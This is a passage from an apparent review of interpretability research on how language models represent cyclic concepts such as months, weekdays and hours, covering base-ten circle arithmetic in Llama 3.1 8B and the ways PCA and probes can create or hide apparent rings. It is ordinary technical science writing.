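Moving the activation along these circles changed the answer. For example, the researchers could set the sum in "four months after March" to 6 instead of 7, which should make the model answer June instead of July. This worked on average, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, and it largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, acknowledges in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that needing such strong steering leaves the explanation incomplete.

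The researchers also identified 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, that write mainly to the directions holding the sum. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. They include nearly all the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after switching off either these 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP.

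| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, steps of 1–7 | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months, steps of 1–12 | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours, steps of 1–24 | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Addition, 1–100 | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to date arithmetic and plain addition. But without these neurons, the model still does far better than guessing, so other parts of the network must contribute. The experiment does not rule out that some of this remaining ability comes from the rings.

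### From August to February

In Llama 3.1 8B, the calculation for "six months after August" seems to run as follows:

1. At the token "August", the activation places the month on the ring of twelve months.
2. Attention copies "six" to the last token at around layer 15, and August follows by layer 18.
3. The layer-18 MLP adds 8 and 6 on several circles at once. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. The total of 504° is the same angle as 144°, which stands for 4. The circle with period 5 also gives 4, and the one with period 2 gives 0 because the sum is even.
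4. These three results fit 4, 14, 24 and 34. Circles with longer periods narrow them down to 14.
5. Later layers convert 14 into February, and by layers 22 to 25 the answer has a place on a ring of months.

The circle with period 2 puts neighbouring numbers, such as 13 and 14, on opposite sides. The circle with period 10 also separates even from odd numbers, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on it and the other larger circles. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons for period 2, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

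Weekdays follow this scheme less neatly because they have no agreed numbering. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into additions, the results were consistently 4 higher than expected with Monday as 1, as if Monday were 5. For steering, however, numbering the days from Saturday as 0 worked best, which the researchers could not fully explain.

The two numberings agree if only the last digit matters. Counting on from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, Sunday 11 and the next Monday 12. These numbers have the same positions as 0, 1 and 2 on the circles used to steer weekdays, which have periods of 2, 5 and 10. This makes the results more coherent, but it doesn't explain why Monday would be 5. The researchers also used the shift of 4 to interpret the same kind of data they had found it in. For weekdays, the effect of switching off the 28 neurons is therefore better evidence than the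 exact numbers.

### Two studies of different places in the model

Engels and colleagues had suggested that models might find the answer in late layers by the Clock or the Pizza method. The findings of Feucht and colleagues conflict with that suggestion but not with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, because the two groups mostly studied different tokens and layers.

| Token | Layers | What the activation contains | Main evidence |
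|---|---|---|---|
| Starting day or month | Up to about 17 | Its position on the ring | Engels and colleagues patched the ring |
| Last token | 15 to 18, before the MLP | The step, then the starting point | Feucht and colleagues patched each separately |
| Last token | 18, after the MLP | The sum as an ordinary number | Feucht and colleagues patched it into additions |
| Last token | About 22 to 25 | The answer on a ring | Both studies found the ring |

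The ring that Engels and colleagues patched is an input to the calculation, and the ring they saw late in Mistral could be its result, so the model need not add on either one. The late ring may just reflect how the model arranges the names it is about to write.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar division between early and late layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models by adding the average difference between the activations for two months. Changing the starting month at its own token worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the final third. They found the same pattern for weekdays and clock hours. They did not look for base-ten sums, so their results support the division by layer and token but are not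 evidence that Mistral or Qwen adds in base ten.

### What is left of the functional explanation

When Llama 3.1 8B does date arithmetic, it reads from its rings of weekdays and months, but most of the evidence indicates that it then adds ordinary numbers. These results contradict the claim that the rings exist because the model rotates them to do this arithmetic. The model would also not need a ring of 24 to do arithmetic on hours, whatever shape hours have at the input token.

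The broader idea that networks form circles because they are useful for addition still fits the evidence well. Llama adds on circles, but their periods are suited to decimal numbers. Goodfire attributes this to the pressure in training to reuse a limited number of parameters. With one mechanism that can add any two numbers, the model doesn't have to learn a separate one for each cycle. But it must then convert the result, and many of its mistakes occur in that step.

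Base-ten circles may matter less in other models, even for ordinary sums. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found 22 directions that largely control the answer when Gemma 4 12B does plain addition and subtraction. The 11 that best matched base-ten circles recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the difference may arise because Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, while Llama writes 14 as a single token.

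*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a small set of neurons handles arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. This gives broader support to the idea that models reuse one mechanism, but it does not show that the same neurons handle dates.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They did not ask which month comes four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September. A model could answer the second question by comparing two positions on the ring, without adding. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February. That step must use a cycle of twelve, because it has to treat 2, 14 and 26 as the same month, and the ring may still play a role in it.

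## How measurement can create or hide a ring

Researchers plotted principal components, trained probes or fitted shapes to activations to find the rings and curves described so far. These methods can produce a ring from data that has none or miss one that is there.

### Why ordered data bends into a horseshoe

Statisticians have known since at least 1970 that PCA and related methods bend ordered data into a horseshoe. They saw the effect when trying to sort archaeological finds by age, and later in counts of species at different distances from a lake. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained it using the voting records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They defined the distance between two members as 1 − exp(−d), where d is the share of votes on which the two disagreed, because d is most informative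 for members who vote alike.

This distance grows more and more slowly. If political views run from 0 to 1, it is 0.39 from one end to the middle and 0.63 from one end to the other. On a straight line, the second figure would be twice the first, so the line has to bend. For many evenly spaced members, the components are approximately sine waves sin(a(x − ½)) and cosine waves cos(a(x − ½)), shifted to average zero, where

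tan(a/2) = −a for the sines, and tan(a/2) = a / (2 + 3a²) for the cosines

Karkada and colleagues later derived the same equations for calendar years, with k = a/2 and σ = 2. The open curve they predict is therefore a case of the horseshoe effect.

The real votes gave two horseshoes, one for each party. PC1 separated the parties, and PC2 and PC3 had nearly equal variances (0.0076 and 0.0063) because the two parties' curves are similar. A ring also produces two components with nearly equal variances, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a ring exists.

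Even a random walk gives curves of this kind. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes n random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. They proved that its position along the kth component after t steps is proportional to

cos(πkt/n) / k

and that this component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

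Such a walk never turns back, and its end is farther from its start than any other point. A plot of PC1 against PC2 shows this correctly as a parabola. But in a plot of PC2 against PC3, the middle two-thirds of the walk form a closed loop almost as tall as it is wide, and the first and last sixths stick out as two tails. A researcher who dropped PC1 as a nuisance could easily mistake the loop for a ring.

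The small number of components isn't evidence of a simple structure either. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of how influenza viruses evolve, found that a few components always hold 95% of a random walk's variance, however many dimensions the walk has. For this reason, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses PCA to follow models through training, treats a trend in its curves as meaningful only because it also appears in the models' errors on unfamiliar data.

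Another kind of false loop comes from neuroscience. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes neurons that all respond with the same brief bump of activity at slightly different times. PCA splits this signal into several components, which resemble the bump, its slope and the slope of its slope. Plotting the bump against its slope traces a closed loop, because both are zero before and after the bump. An ordered list could give a similar loop if some part of the activation responded mainly to values in the middle of the list. The first and last values would be close together only because neither causes a response.

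### Choosing which components to plot

For each cluster they inspected, Engels and colleagues looked at the first four principal components, which can be paired in six ways. They acknowledge that their main plots show the components in which the circle is clearest. With enough plots to choose from, some will look round by chance.

The seven weekdays can lie around a centre in 360 different orders, if direction and starting point don't count. If their positions had no real order, a single plot would have a 1 in 360 chance of showing them in calendar order, and the chance that at least one of six plots did so would be at most 1 in 60. The twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders. Luck could just about explain one ring of weekdays, but not the ring of months or rings of weekdays in several models.

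This calculation doesn't help with years, hours or letters, because any smooth curve already has their values in the right order. The only question is whether the ends of the curve meet, and picking the roundest plot biases the answer towards yes.

### Counting the weights in a circular probe

Fitting a circular probe makes the same kind of choice automatically, because it selects the combination of components that looks most like a circle. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that jPCA, a similar method used in neuroscience to find rotations in brain activity, can find them where none exist.

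To limit overfitting, Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to five principal components. They then trained the probe to produce cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7) for day number k. The probe has five weights for each output, ten in all. The targets are 14 numbers, two for each day, but only 12 are free because the seven cosines sum to zero, as do the seven sines.

Ten weights can nearly fit 12 free numbers whatever the data look like. If the weekdays were seven points in no particular order, the probe would still explain on average 10/12, or 83%, of the variance in its targets. A typical day would land 0.4 radii from its proper place, less than half the distance between neighbouring days. With a sixth component, the probe could perfectly fit any order of the days around the circle, including alphabetical order.

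The table gives the average share of variance that a probe would explain for values in no order.

| Concept | Values | Two components | Five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 33% | 83% |
| Months | 12 | 18% | 45% |
| Hours | 24 | 9% | 22% |

Engels and colleagues used 49 weekday prompts, but these had only seven different targets. If the seven prompts for Monday have similar activations, they count as little more than one point. For hours, the probe is much less likely to fit unordered values, but it can still fit an open curve.

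The weekday ring in Mistral doesn't depend on this probe, because the SAE search had found a plane for it without using the weekday labels. A probe in that plane has only four weights. Of the two probes trained at layer 8, only the one in the SAE plane still worked at layer 6. Overfitting could also explain this, since an overfitted probe would rely partly on chance patterns in the layer it was trained on.

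### How a real ring can disappear

A real ring lies in PC2 and PC3 when PC1 captures something that varies more, such as how strongly the feature is active, the clock time in the sentence or the number of tokens in a name. A plot of PC1 against PC2 then shows only one of the ring's two dimensions, so a ring of weekdays appears folded in half.

Dropping PC1 reveals the ring in this case but creates a false loop in the random walk, so a researcher needs a separate reason to drop it. One good reason is that PC1 tracks something measurable that is unrelated to the order. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that it tracked the number of tokens in the names of US states.

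The way researchers present the words can also damage a ring. A word shown on its own keeps all its meanings, which pulls "May", also a verb, out of place. If the tokenizer splits a word, researchers must also choose which piece to read. Singh averaged the activations over all the pieces, such as "Sept" and "ember", so as not to favour any one of them. But a transformer reads from left to right, so the activation on "Sept" cannot contain anything about the rest of the word. If only the last piece has a place on the ring, and the first adds something unrelated, averaging them cuts the month's distance from the centre in half. Months that are single tokens keep their full distance, which makes the ring uneven.

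Singh's score for a straight line also can't be used to identify a ring, even under ideal conditions. The same perfect ring of months would score anywhere from 0.56 to 0.79 depending on how PCA happens to rotate it, and the upper end is close to the 0.81 that Singh found for digits. Researchers therefore can't use a high score to rule out a ring or a low score to establish one.

### Distances, shuffled labels and missing values

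The most direct test compares distances in the full activation space. PCA and probes can leave out a dimension, which can hide the gap in an open curve.

The measured distance between two values also includes everything else that differs between their sentences, which can make an open curve look closed. Suppose twelve values lie on a semicircle, with neighbours 1 apart and the ends 7 apart, and unrelated differences add 25 to every squared distance. The measured distances are then 5.1 and 8.6, so the ends seem only 1.7 times as far apart as neighbours, instead of 7 times. Averaging each value over many sentences reduces the problem. Using the same sentences for every value, as Gupta and colleagues did when they swapped the weekdays in web text, reduces it much more.

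Modell and colleagues measured the shortest route through neighbouring points from 1900 to every later year, so they didn't have to choose a shape in advance. Dyer and Kording show why this can work where PCA fails, using a dinosaur drawn with a single line. The drawing's points have the same principal components as a shapeless cloud, but Isomap, a method built on such routes, would reveal that the whole drawing is one line.

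Shuffling the labels shows how well a method fits when there is no order to find, but all prompts for the same day must keep the same label. For the 49 weekday prompts, swapping labels between whole days gives the circular probe a correct baseline of 83%. Shuffling the 49 labels individually would give a baseline of only about 10%, which would make a meaningless ring look convincing. Even the correct shuffle only rules out disorder and can't distinguish a ring from an open curve, because both are equally well ordered.

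Leaving out a value during training is another safeguard. If the days are in order, a probe trained without Wednesday should still put it in the right place. The five-component probe isn't suitable for this test because it can fit any six days exactly, including their noise, so the test needs fewer components. Placing Wednesday correctly doesn't show that the days form a ring, since Wednesday has a neighbour on each side on an open curve too. Leaving out the first or last value is more informative, because those values have two neighbours only on a ring. In the experiment by Štefánik and colleagues, every error for days and months fell on the first item, so their test was weakest where it could have distinguished a ring from an open curve.

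### Comparing several shapes

A good fit to a circle means more if other shapes fit worse. Tiblias and colleagues call their method of comparing shapes by their ideal distances supervised multi-dimensional scaling. If d_ij is the ideal distance between values i and j, they look for the matrix W that minimises

sum over pairs of ( |W(x_i − x_j)|² − d_ij² )²

Here x_i is an activation, and W projects it into three dimensions. They then measure the error on activations that they did not use to find W:

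S = sum over pairs of ( |W(x_i − x_j)| − d_ij )² / sum over pairs of d_ij²

The score is −log S. The seven candidates are a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two versions of a circle, and unordered clusters. Because several shapes often score almost equally well, the researchers repeated each fit on many splits of the data. They preferred a shape only if its average score was the best and differed significantly from those of all the others.

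The experiments covered eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Every prompt described three people and ended with a question about them. The table shows the results at the last token of the prompt for the five models trained to follow instructions.

| What the prompts varied | Question | Best shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | Who was first? | Circle in all five | 2.5–3.3 |
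| Day of the year | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters in all five | 6.0–8.5 |
| Day of the year | Who was born in a cold or warm month? | Clusters in three, logarithmic semicircle in two | 6.0–7.5 |
| Historical event, 1900–2000 | Who is oldest? | Semicircle in all five | 2.0–2.6 |
| Length of an activity, 1 day to 4 years | Whose ends first? | Logarithmic line in all five | 2.8–3.4 |
| How often something happens, daily to every 6 years | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line in all five | 3.7–3.9 |

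The historical events support the prediction of an open curve for years particularly well, because the prompts contained no years. In one prompt, for example, Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope, so the model had to supply the date. The logarithmic lines are less convincing because the researchers spaced the durations and frequencies logarithmically, and they say this could have caused the result.

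The first three rows show that the question in a prompt can affect whether a ring appears. The prompts contained the same kinds of dates, and the activations at the date itself formed a ring. At the last token, the ring remained only if the question was about the order of the dates. A researcher who read only the last token of a prompt about seasons might conclude that the model had no ring of dates.

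Some shape has to come first in any comparison, even if none of them fits. For example, a circle fitted the historical events best in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which has no instruction training. A circle would put 2000 next to 1900. But the model answered only 1% of these questions correctly, and its score of 1.10 was the lowest of the eight.

With this method, an open curve may fit a circle well, as with the hours, but a true ring can't fit a line or semicircle well, because a linear projection can't separate two points that coincide. A poor fit to the line and the semicircle is therefore better evidence for a ring than a good fit to the circle. For dates, the semicircle came second to the circle in Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, so the case for a closed ring at this token depends on how much better the circle fit.

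### What changing the activation can show

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the models use these shapes. They added noise to the last token of each date in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in only the two dimensions of the fitted circle reduced accuracy about as much as noise in a fitted space of 500 dimensions. Noise in random directions had no detectable effect unless it covered at least 100 dimensions. The model therefore relies on those two dimensions for the date, but the test can't show whether the dates form a ring, a horseshoe or scattered points, because noise would destroy the information in each case.

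The same limit applies to patching one value over another. If replacing "Monday" with "Friday" changes the answer, the patched directions carry information about which day it is, but the days could still form a ring, a line or some other shape.

To test whether a ring is closed, a researcher would have to steer along the section that joins the last value to the first and compare the effects with those on the other sections. On a ring of months, moving from December to January should have about the same effect as moving from March to April. If the curve is open, steering directly from the last value to the first would cross a gap where the model's own activations never fall, and the output would probably jump or turn into something unrelated. Gupta and colleagues' sensitivity maps already allow this comparison for weekdays, because they cover the whole circle. Fitting a closed curve and reporting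 only that steering along it works would not be enough.

### From a sphere of stars to spherical harmonics

Tiblias and colleagues also applied their method to cities, comparing four shapes for the Earth's surface. A sphere fitted best in all three models they tested, ahead of a flat map and a cylinder. However, such a comparison can only rank the shapes researchers think to include. A study of the night sky shows how a good fit can still be incomplete.

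In 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place stars on a sphere. Their prompts asked about closeness in the sky for 188 stars and constellations, and a linear map could recover the positions of these objects on the celestial sphere from the activations. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the data. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, their theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of waves on a ring. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z, so plotting them gives a sphere. But the theory also predicts five harmonics of degree 2, such as xy and x² − y², and seven of degree 3.

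Nobody had looked for these higher harmonics in the models. In the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues found that principal components 1 to 4 matched the degree 1 harmonics, components 5 to 8 matched degree 2, and degree 3 came next. Degree 1 took up four components instead of three because PC1 mainly separated stars from constellations. Five of the seven models had the harmonics in this order.

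The researchers also controlled for their choice of components. They searched the first four components for the three-dimensional space that best matched the sky, then repeated the search after shuffling the objects. The average cosine similarity to the true positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, it was 0.73, compared with 0.17. Because the shuffled data went through the same search, the freedom to choose components can't explain the difference.

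Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation is a set of spherical harmonics rather than a sphere, but the sphere is still there as the degree-1 part, and each star keeps its neighbours. The higher harmonics bend the surface into more dimensions, much as the twice-a-year wave bends the ring of months into a saddle. This changes the distances between stars. Harmonics of degree 2 have equal values at opposite points of the sky, so they increase the distance between stars 90° apart but not between opposite stars. A linear probe for position could not have shown this because it has only three outputs.

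The link to word counts is less certain. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose co-occurrences were significantly related to positions in the sky, which favours the result they were looking for. In these books, degree 1 reached a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Degree 2 was only 0.39, barely above the 0.35 that marks the top 5% of shuffles. They attribute the weaker match to having only 131,000 tokens of text. In their simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would reproduce the sphere as clearly as the model does.
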